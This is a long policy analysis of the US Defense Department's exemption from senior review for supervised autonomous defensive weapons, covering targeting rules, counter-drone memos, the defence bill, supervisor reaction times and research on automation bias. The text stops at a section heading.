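Jammers can be exempt without having a supervisor or being limited to local defence, because another exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

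### People inside the target

The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the department's dictionary of military terms. In ordinary military use, it means equipment and supplies, including helicopters, patrol boats and tanks. A weapon that selects a helicopter is therefore selecting materiel in this sense, even though the crew will probably die. The 2012 ban on "selecting humans as targets" also failed to cover weapons that select crewed vehicles.

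So limiting targets to materiel protects a person on foot much better than a person in a vehicle. This difference matters little for a gun that fires only at rockets and mortar shells, which have nobody inside. It matters more for the ship version of Phalanx, which can also engage helicopters and small boats. The supervisor then has to judge both what the object is and who is aboard, and a radar track gives almost no information about who is aboard.

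The Pentagon could limit the exemption to targets with nobody aboard. That would remove the problem, but exempt weapons could no longer fire automatically at piloted aircraft in a mass attack on a ship. A compromise might be to require a person to approve any target that could be crewed, unless the ship is already under attack.

### An armed robot near a town

Suppose the Army wants a robot truck to carry ammunition to forward units. It has a machine gun on the roof, and software that recognises vehicles and drones and fires at those it classifies as threats. An operator 15 km away watches through a camera and can stop the gun. The route passes the edge of a town.

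The flow chart has four questions about a weapon like this, and if the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process.

- **Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or will it be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon?** No. The design is new, and the gun can choose its own targets.
- **Is it a supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends an installation or platform with people against time-critical or saturation attacks?** No. Nobody is aboard.
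- **Is it a supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel?** Yes, so it needs no senior review.
- **Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?** No, but the previous answer has already settled the matter.

The answers are the same when the robot is in a town. A pickup truck that speeds out of a side street towards the robot is a materiel target whether its driver is a fighter or a civilian. The operator may have a few seconds and a poor view through the windscreen to tell which.

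The Army could still get the third answer wrong. The gun is a supervised weapon only if the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and a first burst into a family car would surely be unacceptable. The gun should go to senior review if the operator cannot react in time, if the software can select people on foot, or if the Army plans to use the robot to hold a road. But the Army, which wants the weapon, makes these judgements itself.

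The 2012 directive would have required senior approval for the same robot before development and again before fielding, because it is not a crewed platform. A senior review under the 2023 directive would have included the risks to people and things that are not targets, in this case the town.

### Objections and the Pentagon's reasons

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, criticised the 2023 directive as a whole but was fairly mild about this exemption. It objected that the directive distinguishes weapons that target people from weapons that target equipment mainly by loosening the rules for the second group, but conceded that the exception "may be legitimate". It mistakenly described the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous, although they can select their own targets. It objected more strongly that the directive still allows weapons that target people after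 a senior review, which the Pentagon can waive. It wants a ban on those weapons and rules that keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in the definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The organisation feared that the new wording would leave out harm to people or objects near a correctly chosen target. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. But if the robot near the town hit the houses behind the pickup, that would now count as an unintended engagement only if someone judged the damage unacceptable.

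Neither version of the directive gives a reason for the exemption, and Horowitz argued only later that ordinary reviews are enough. In January 2023 he described the rewrite as "clarifications and refinements" meant to clear up confusion, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

That description fits networked defence reasonably well, since the 2012 text was unclear about where a weapon protecting a base had to be. It fits the clause on uncrewed vehicles badly because that clause changed the substance of the policy. Supervised guns on those vehicles needed senior review before 2023 and have not needed it since. The argument from ordinary reviews is also weaker for these guns, because navies have decades of experience with guns that shoot down missiles at sea, but nobody has a comparable record with armed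 robots on roads.

### The counter-drone memos

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval. The memo told officials who review counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk. It also ordered a single approval process to cut the time for authorising software on military networks from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that had already passed testing.

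A corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, updated the September directions. Vincent reported that senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Hegseth wrote in both documents that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

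Unauthorised drone flights over US bases have surged, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and slow paperwork is dangerous if one of the drones attacks. Parts of the September memo could even improve safety, because the task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures so that each service does not have to start from scratch.

Vincent's reports do not mention Directive 3000.09, and nothing in them suggests that the memos change which weapons are exempt. But the memos may change how officials decide doubtful cases. If an official decides that a new drone gun is not exempt, it goes to senior review, and someone might then log the wait as a risk of inaction. Deciding that the gun is exempt avoids that entry, and Vincent describes no matching record for the risk of approving a weapon too quickly. The senior review is also a restriction that the Pentagon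 imposed on itself, so Hegseth's phrase could easily apply to it.

### Section 113 of the defence bill

Congress is encouraging the same kind of weapon. Section 111 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Army 180 days to set standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect ground vehicles from small drones. Section 113 of the later, negotiated bill has the same title, so the draft shows what its sponsors had in mind, although the negotiators may have changed the wording.

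The weapons would have to detect, track and physically intercept drones "with minimal operator intervention". They would also need mesh networking, meaning direct links between vehicles, so that one vehicle's gun could fire at a target detected by another vehicle's sensor. The Army would have to make the equipment work together across a brigade and report to Congress within 90 days of setting the standards.

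Weapons of this kind could easily fit the 2023 exemption. Small drones are materiel, they often come in large numbers, and networked defence of crewed vehicles is exempt. Minimal intervention is also compatible with supervision. But the draft does not require anyone to be able to stop the weapon, and it leaves any further requirements to the Secretary of the Army.

It would also be hard to say who the supervisor is if one vehicle's camera spots a drone and a second vehicle's gun fires at it. The first crew may have the best view of the target but can't control the gun. The second crew can stop the gun but may see only a symbol on a screen. The standards could settle which crew has the veto and what it must be able to see. This question hardly arose in 2012, when the exemption covered only onboard defence of vehicles.

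The House and Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed.

### Why the category matters for AI contracts

AI companies that sell to the Pentagon have to decide which weapons their models may help to operate, and supervised defence is an awkward case. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about "fully autonomous weapons", a category the directive does not contain. According to Just Security, the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means is a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

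A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, one of the least controversial autonomous weapons, if the term means that the weapon selects and engages targets without further human input. If the term means that no human is involved at all, the ban would not cover any weapon with a supervisor, including the robot truck near the town. A company that wanted to allow the ship's gun and prohibit the robot truck would have to write limits on targets, places and reaction times into the contract.

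The Pentagon's preferred term, "any lawful use", does not distinguish weapons that need senior review from exempt ones either. That distinction comes from the directive, which is department policy, and both kinds of weapon can be lawful. A company could instead promise to follow Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, but its limits would then change whenever the Pentagon rewrote the directive. The White House now wants the directive reviewed every year.

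## Is there time for a supervisor to intervene?

A veto works only if the supervisor can complete it before the weapon does the damage. The time available is a distance divided by a speed:

*time available = (distance at detection − distance at the last useful intercept) ÷ closing speed*

The last useful intercept is the nearest point at which destroying the target still protects the ship or base. If a missile breaks up 50 metres from a ship, the debris may still hit it. The time needed is a sum:

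*time needed = noticing + deciding + acting + communication delay*

Noticing means realising that something may be wrong with the track. Acting includes the supervisor's hand movement and the weapon's response. The communication delay is close to zero for a crew connected to its gun by wire, but not for someone supervising by satellite.

The first formula overstates the supervisor's time, because a gun in automatic mode fires when the target comes within range rather than at the last useful intercept. A supervisor who wants to prevent the first round has to act before then. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, Phalanx in automatic mode prioritises threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 18 seconds. Counting from first radar contact at 18.5 km, the supervisor has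 about 50 seconds before the gun fires. Both times halve for a missile that is twice as fast. They are approximate, because the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* fact sheet lists the gun's range as classified.

### Three illustrative cases

These cases use round numbers and do not describe any particular weapon.

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1.5 km of a gun's useful range in 5 seconds, and the gun may fire at any moment in that time.

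The radar detects a single drone at 5 km, flying at 50 metres a second. That leaves 100 seconds if the gun can still usefully hit it at the fence, or 90 if the gun has to stop it 500 metres out.

If **twenty of the same drones** arrive together, the supervisor still has 100 seconds in total, but only 5 for each. That is as little as in the missile case, although the drones fly at a sixth of the missile's speed.

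### How long do people take?

Few public measurements of gun crews vetoing engagements seem to exist. The best available substitutes are timings from real emergencies. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, includes several. These timings do not come from experiments, and accidents probably over-represent slow reactions.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots took 11 seconds to identify correctly what they had lost. (They then misread the aircraft's behaviour, and all 228 people aboard died.)

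A case from the Kosovo war in 1999 more closely resembles a veto. The crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon by its camera towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The decision took about nine seconds, even though the officer already had the controls in hand and was watching the target closely.

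Some of Scharre's other timings are far longer. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took eight minutes to discover that a vital valve was closed, and Apollo 13's astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to trace their strange instrument readings to the source. But those people had to diagnose a fault, whereas a gun's supervisor only needs to see that the target is wrong, without working out why the computer chose it.

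If a supervisor needs roughly nine seconds to intervene, the one in the missile case is four seconds too slow, while the one watching a single drone has plenty of time. A well-drilled supervisor with one button and a clear warning could presumably react faster.

Scharre also compares defence against a mass of missiles to fast chess. When a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, a human adds nothing to a computer's play and may introduce errors. The analogy is imperfect because a chess computer has complete information about the position, while a gun's radar does not receive what the crew heard on the radio. A supervisor who already knows that a friendly helicopter is due can use that knowledge very quickly.

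### Stopping one shot, a series or the whole weapon

A supervisor can block one engagement before the weapon fires, halt a series of engagements after the first mistake, or switch the weapon off. These options differ a lot in the time they need and in their drawbacks.

| Illustrative case | Stop the first shot | Stop later shots | Switch the weapon off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, 5 seconds left | Very unlikely, since the gun may fire at once | Yes, if the gun has more targets | Yes, but a second missile would meet no defence |
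| One drone, 100 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably with time to switch it on again |
| Twenty drones, 5 seconds each | For some of the drones | Yes | Yes, but the remaining drones could get through |

Switching off is feasible in every case, and it is the form of intervention that US policy sets out most plainly. The AI principles in the Department of Defense directive include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But a supervisor can respond only after the system has demonstrated the behaviour. By then it may already have fired at something, and switching it off would be little help if that first target was an airliner.

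Scharre acknowledges that even a person who approves every shot may not realise that the system is failing until it has failed, so the person mainly helps by limiting the damage.

### Damage before the weapon stops

For a gun, a rough measure of that damage is the rate of fire multiplied by the time the supervisor takes to intervene. The manufacturer, General Dynamics, lists Phalanx's higher rate of fire in *Naval Platform Systems*, and it comes to 75 rounds a second. At that rate, the gun fires 375 rounds if the supervisor takes 5 seconds to stop it, 675 at the Kosovo officer's 9 seconds, and 825, more than half the magazine, at 11 seconds.

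These figures are upper limits because they assume continuous fire. According to NavWeaps, the gun's software matches the length of each burst to the type of target. TWZ estimates that the land version carries enough ammunition for five to nine engagements. If its magazine and rate of fire match those of the ship's gun, that is roughly 170 to 310 rounds per engagement, or two to four seconds of firing. A supervisor who needs five seconds to veto would therefore usually be too late to shorten the first burst, but could prevent the next one.

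The number of rounds fired is also a poor guide to harm. Most of 375 rounds fired over open ocean will fall in the sea, but near a harbour they may land on people. Missile batteries fire far fewer shots, but each can destroy an aircraft. If a battery launched an interceptor every five seconds, a supervisor who took nine seconds to intervene would stop it after the second launch. An operator who can abort interceptors in flight, as Patriot's can, has some extra time to intervene.

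### Scharre's argument about operational risk

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach.

Scharre illustrates this with weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew knows or suspects. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for one. If both had the same faulty sensor, the Harpy would have far more time to find a wrong target. But a Harpy can hit only one target, while an autonomous drone carrying several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

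A supervisor reduces damage potential only by acting quickly enough. Scharre compares a supervisor who can't do so to an inattentive person in a self-driving car moving through dense traffic at highway speed. The steering wheel gives that person "merely the illusion of control". An attentive driver in a slow car could use the same wheel to prevent a great deal of harm.

Scharre then considers the use of many identical weapons. They share the same software, so conditions that fool one may fool all of them, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, a fault that testing had missed. If ten guns misidentified the same helicopter and their supervisors each took five seconds to intervene, the guns could fire a total of 3,750 rounds. The supervisors might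 make up for the shared error by reacting independently, but not if they all relied on the same wrong label.

A low failure rate can also mislead. Scharre points out that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft in each encounter may look safe to the officials approving it. But a large air campaign can involve millions of encounters between air defences and friendly aircraft, and one million encounters at that rate would produce about 100 hits.

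How much of this applies to local defence depends on the weapon. A ship's gun has a short reach and about 20 seconds of ammunition, so it can't "run rampant" as Scharre fears a long-range autonomous drone could. A network of missile batteries comes closer to that danger, especially if one piece of software supplies tracks to all of them.

Scharre prefers that a person approve each engagement. This requirement acts like a circuit breaker, the rule that halts trading when share prices fall too fast, because each shot has to wait for a new decision. Supervision with a veto is weaker, since the weapon keeps going while the supervisor thinks. Militaries have selfish reasons to want approval for each shot. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* explains that the danger of friendly fire at speeds beyond human intervention encourages them to keep people in the decision as a fail-safe.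 But Scharre accepts that approving each shot may be impossible in a saturation attack, and considers the military value of supervised defensive weapons clear.

### One supervisor, many targets

If the supervisor facing twenty drones needs nine seconds to check each one, they can check only 11 in 100 seconds. The other nine get through if the gun needs approval to fire, while in automatic mode it can fire at all nine unchecked. A Phalanx supervisor has even less time. When six missiles approach at 300 metres a second, there are 18 seconds between prioritisation and firing, or 3 seconds for each missile.

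More supervisors would help. Four people would have 20 seconds for each of the twenty drones if they could divide up the tracks without confusion. But the attacker chooses how many drones to send, and can probably add drones more easily than the defender can add trained supervisors.

A supervisor may also not need to examine every target separately. Someone who sees twenty drones approaching in formation can reasonably judge them as a group and then look for anything that does not belong, such as a medical helicopter crossing behind them. A veto has an advantage over approval here, because the supervisor has to act once to protect the helicopter instead of twenty times to authorise the shots.

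Supervision works only if the odd track stands out. A display that marked the helicopter as slower, higher and on a different course might let the supervisor find it in a few seconds. If the display showed 21 identical symbols, the supervisor would have to check them one by one. Even with enough time, supervisors may trust the computer's label too readily.

### Remote supervisors and lost links

Supervising a weapon from a distance adds delay. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and back down. The supervisor needs one such trip to receive the picture and another to send the veto, which takes about half a second in total, not counting encryption or video processing.

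A total delay of two seconds would use up 40% of the time in the missile case but only 2% in the case of a single drone. With twenty drones, it would still add only two seconds overall, because new pictures keep arriving while the supervisor works. Once a gun has started firing, though, it would fire another 150 rounds during a two-second delay.

An unreliable link is more serious than a slow one. Scharre says it matters that the crews of existing supervised weapons are usually on site, because they have a wired connection and can physically disable the weapon if the controls fail. A remote supervisor can act only through software, and an enemy who hacked it could both make the weapon fire at the wrong targets and block the command to stop.

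Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails. For uncrewed vehicles, Scharre describes three options:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already authorised, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it still attacks only authorised targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-deadly:** it may also choose and attack new targets.

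The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost links prohibited the last two for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 directive omits that rule. Scharre thinks a fail-dangerous setting might be justified. But a vehicle with that setting would defend itself with no supervisor able to intervene, so it should not qualify for the exemption.

The right setting probably depends on who would suffer from a mistake. An armed supply robot that loses its link near a town should hold fire, because losing a robot is better than killing a family in a car. The case for lethal self-defence is stronger for an uncrewed vessel in an empty stretch of sea, although a supervisor who has lost the link can no longer check that the area is empty.

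Holding fire when the link to a remote supervisor fails is harder to justify on a crewed ship or base, because people could be killed and an enemy would have a reason to jam the link. The sensible fallback is a second supervisor beside the gun, with a wired control and authority to take over.

### Can better sensors and slower targets restore the time?

Many new supervised weapons will face drones, which Defense Secretary Hegseth called "the defining threat of our time" in the memo that Vincent reported. Drones are often much slower than missiles. Radars can detect targets farther away, and networks can pass on warnings from elsewhere. So the shortage of time may be mostly a problem of old guns and fast missiles.

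Detecting a threat from farther away gives a supervisor more time to intervene, but the gain is smaller against faster threats. An extra 3 km of warning adds 10 seconds against a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, and a minute against a drone travelling at 50. For a single slow drone, a supervisor could have time to look at a camera image, call the control tower and still stop the gun.

Better sensors can help only so much against low-flying missiles. The curve of the Earth hides a missile 5 metres above the sea from a radar 20 metres up until it is about 28 km away. If the gun opens fire at 3,600 metres, that leaves about 80 seconds before firing if the missile travels at 300 metres a second, but only 24 if it travels at 1,000. A more powerful radar on the same mast would not change this. An aircraft or another ship could detect the missile earlier, if it had a working link to the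 gun.

A sensor can also detect a target well before a person can recognise it. The F-15E's crew had a position for their target before they launched, but they had only 12 seconds with a picture clear enough to reveal the mistake. A radar may detect a small object at 5 km that no camera can identify until it is 1 km away. If the object approaches at 50 metres a second, it arrives 100 seconds after detection, but the supervisor has only the last 20 seconds to identify it and intervene.

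A slow target gives the supervisor time to intervene only if the gun holds its fire. A gun that detected the drone at 5 km and fired at 3,600 metres would shoot after 28 seconds, not 100. Its owner could set it to hold fire until slow targets came closer, which would give the supervisor more time but leave less for a second burst if the first missed.

A longer detection range helps least against large numbers of drones. If the radar detects the twenty drones at 10 km instead of 5 km, the supervisor has 10 seconds for each drone instead of 5. The attacker can reduce that to 5 seconds again by sending forty drones.

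### The attacks that the exemption covers

For crewed ships and bases, the exemption from senior review covers only time-critical and saturation attacks. It therefore relies on supervision when supervisors have the least time for it. They have either a few seconds in total or a longer period to divide among many targets.

Local defence weapons are automated because an attack may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. Vetoing a shot takes a similar amount of noticing, deciding and acting, so there is rarely time for a considered veto either. When a supervisor does have time to judge a lone target properly, there is usually time to seek their approval, and much less need for automatic fire. The main exception is a large attack by slow targets, where a supervisor can't approve every shot but may be able to pick out one that is wrong.

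How much a supervisor can prevent therefore depends on the kind of attack. With a good display and a minute's warning, a supervisor could prevent some wrongful engagements during a drone swarm attack. If the threat is a fast missile at close range, the supervisor can realistically prevent only a second mistake. Someone has to prevent the first one earlier, when deciding whether to put the gun in automatic mode and what it may fire at.

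This is hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement that operators can stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage. A gun that leaves five seconds to react arguably fails that requirement, and so loses the exemption, in the kind of attack the exemption was written for. The Pentagon could answer that the requirement applies to the whole engagement, including the minute or so before the gun fires, or that a wrong first shot is unlikely enough to accept. The first answer depends on the supervisor having useful information during that minute. The second hardly depends on the supervisor, because the chance of a wrong first shot depends mostly on the gun and the airspace around it.

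## Will a supervisor notice that the weapon is wrong?

Even with a full minute to act, a supervisor will let a wrongful engagement go ahead if nothing about it looks wrong. To notice a mistake, the supervisor needs information that does not come from the weapon, and must pay attention to it. They also need the skill to interpret it and the willingness to overrule the weapon.

Each of these can fail, and their chances of success multiply. Suppose, using made-up figures, that when a weapon picks a wrong target, the supervisor has information that would reveal the mistake in 90% of cases, is paying attention in 80% of those, understands the information in 90% of what remains, and is then willing to act 90% of the time. The supervisor would then act on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%, of the mistakes and fail to act on about two in five, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the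 time.

### When the display shows only the weapon's own data

If a business jet meets Phalanx's three conditions for a threat, on closing range, heading and speed, the supervisor's display shows a threat symbol with the jet's range, speed and heading. These numbers fit the label because the software used them to assign it. The supervisor might notice if the software misapplied its rules, but not if the rules picked out the wrong object.

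A supervisor with no other information can't tell wrong engagements from right ones, so they will veto both at the same rate. If a weapon chooses 1,000 engagements and 5 are wrong, the supervisor would have to veto about 60% of all engagements to stop 3 of the 5, blocking 597 real defences in the process. More training or closer attention would not improve this ratio.

A flight schedule, a radio call from the pilot, a lookout with binoculars or a camera image could help a supervisor notice a wrong label, because each can contradict it. A second screen that repeats the same track wouldn't help. The unprocessed radar picture is a less independent check because it comes from the same sensor, but an experienced operator might notice something in it that the software ignores.

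Networks can make it harder to tell whether information is independent. If one ship's computer labels a track hostile and shares the label, three other consoles may display it too, and a supervisor could easily mistake the four matching displays for four separate identifications.

### Automation bias, complacency and long watches

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it causes: errors of commission, in which someone acts on the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A supervisor who wrongly trusts an automatic gun and lets it fire at the wrong target makes something like an error of omission, because the gun fires unless they intervene. If the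 gun needs approval to fire, the same misplaced trust leads the supervisor to approve the shot, which is an error of commission.

Some trust in the weapon is reasonable. If 995 of every 1,000 engagements are right, a supervisor who assumes the next one is right will nearly always be correct. Trust becomes a bias when the supervisor ignores evidence against the label or stops looking for it.

Complacency means checking a machine less because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a computer flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant at a high or low level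 or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So people could see the failures when they looked, but they seem to have looked less when they had other work to do.

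This result is fairly hopeful for a supervisor with no other duties, but worrying for one who also handles the radio and tracks other contacts. But a half-hour session is much shorter than a watch of several hours, and real failures are probably much rarer than simulated ones. If a weapon makes 5 mistakes in 1,000 engagements, many supervisors would never see a mistake.

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, even without automation. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Shorter shifts should help, although a well-rested supervisor can still be complacent.

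Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that the bias can affect teams as well as individuals. A second supervisor may therefore add less protection than expected, especially if both people rely on the same label.

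Time pressure probably makes a supervisor less likely to notice that the weapon is wrong. Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) draws largely on aviation to argue that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgency can strengthen this tendency. It advises against high levels of automation in military command and control, because the environment changes quickly and decision aids are not perfectly reliable. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that automation bias is most intense in the same conditions that create the military need for autonomous weapons.

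### Tests of people working with military AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

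They changed it 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to have made people more willing to follow it, but this willingness fell among those who knew it best. People also switched about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This fits the argument about pressure, but the effect is modest.

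A high rate of switching does not necessarily show bias, because these figures combine good advice with bad. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they did little better than guessing. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have got them 2.5. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

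In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, and the comparison group got 52%. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was good, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it, which was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

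Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% is probably too high, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they had already given the correct answer and kept it after the AI agreed. If 236 cadets each do five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involve AI advice, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those where the cadet's first answer matched the AI's advice.

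A much larger military study also found distrust of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were tested with a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

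The Israeli result is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It is weaker evidence about supervised weapons, because a soldier can trust a computer less than another source and still not notice that its target is wrong. Distrust alone is enough to stop a strike that needs the soldier's approval, but not to stop an automatic gun, which fires unless someone intervenes.

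In experiments run in 2024, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot. Some scenes came with software that detects and labels objects on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that the software made no significant difference to people's choices, at least in simple situations where they felt confident in what they could see. Labels may matter more to people who can't see the target for themselves, such as a supervisor watching a radar track.

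### From students and the public to trained crews

None of these experiments tested a trained air defence crew with a supervised weapon. Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. The later cadet results count against this argument, since the cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice from the AI.

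The reason the cadets did better is less clear. West Point's teaching about AI and decisions in war may well explain it, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets also volunteered, for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

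Training may reduce automation bias without eliminating it, which would reconcile the cadet result with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias. Cadets still followed wrong advice in about one trial in twelve.

The aircraft tests also probably overstate how well a gun crew would do on watch, because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. A supervisor usually sees the weapon's label first, and may never form a separate opinion to compare with it. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the tests could not measure errors of omission. These are the errors a supervisor of an automatic gun is most likely to make.

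The percentages from public samples are therefore not much use for trained crews, and the cadet figures are at best a rough guide. The findings about attention should apply better to them, because the research includes experts and trained people also have to divide their attention between tasks.

### Three mistakes prevented, twenty defences interrupted

A supervisor can also mistakenly stop a correct engagement. Suppose the same weapon, with 5 wrong engagements in 1,000, has a supervisor with some independent information, who stops 60% of the wrong engagements and 2% of the 995 correct ones. The supervisor prevents 3 wrong engagements and lets 2 go ahead, but also interrupts about 20 real defences, so about 20 of the 23 vetoes are mistakes.

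This supervisor is 30 times as likely to veto a wrong engagement as a right one, but right engagements outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1. The evidence that an engagement is wrong therefore has to be very strong before a veto is more likely to be right than wrong. A radio call from an airliner at exactly the track's position might be strong enough, but an odd-looking track is not.

The same supervisor would look much better with a worse weapon:

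| Wrong engagements per 1,000 | Wrong engagements stopped | Real defences interrupted | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |

The vetoes prevent 3 mistakes and cause 20 interruptions, so they are worthwhile if the average wrongful engagement does more than about seven times as much harm as the average interrupted defence (20 ÷ 3 is about 6.7). That is likely if the wrong targets are airliners and most interruptions end harmlessly, with the supervisor letting the gun resume or another weapon stopping the missile. If most interruptions end with a missile hitting a crowded ship, the crew would be safer without the vetoes.

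Crews and commanders will probably notice the 20 mistaken vetoes more than the 3 correct ones. A mistaken veto leaves a real missile on its way, and everyone aboard may learn who stopped the gun, while a correct veto lets an aircraft fly on. A commander who reads the log will see that the supervisor was wrong in 20 of 23 vetoes, and may reasonably tell the crew to veto only when they are certain.

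Suppose the supervisor obeys and now stops only 0.1% of real defences, but also only 20% of wrongful engagements. The supervisor then stops one real defence and one wrongful engagement. The log looks far better, but 4 of the 5 wrongful engagements go ahead.

Fear of blame may also make supervisors less likely to intervene. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor who lets a gun in automatic mode fire at an airliner has failed to act, and so may be blamed less than one who stops the gun just before a missile hits.

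Whether supervisors question the weapon depends largely on what commanders reward. An article on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people see exercising judgement as a duty or a hindrance. If a navy grades crews on how many missiles they intercept and gives no credit for justified vetoes, supervisors will learn not to intervene. But a friendly-fire accident can make commanders much more cautious, as it did when the Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode.

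Designers might add an alarm that sounds when a track looks doubtful. If it were as accurate as this supervisor, 20 out of 23 alarms would be false. Parasuraman and Riley found in *Humans and Automation*, their 1997 paper on how people use and misuse machines, that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation. They added that this often happens because designers ignore how rare the event is when setting the alarm's sensitivity.

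### Can better displays and training help?

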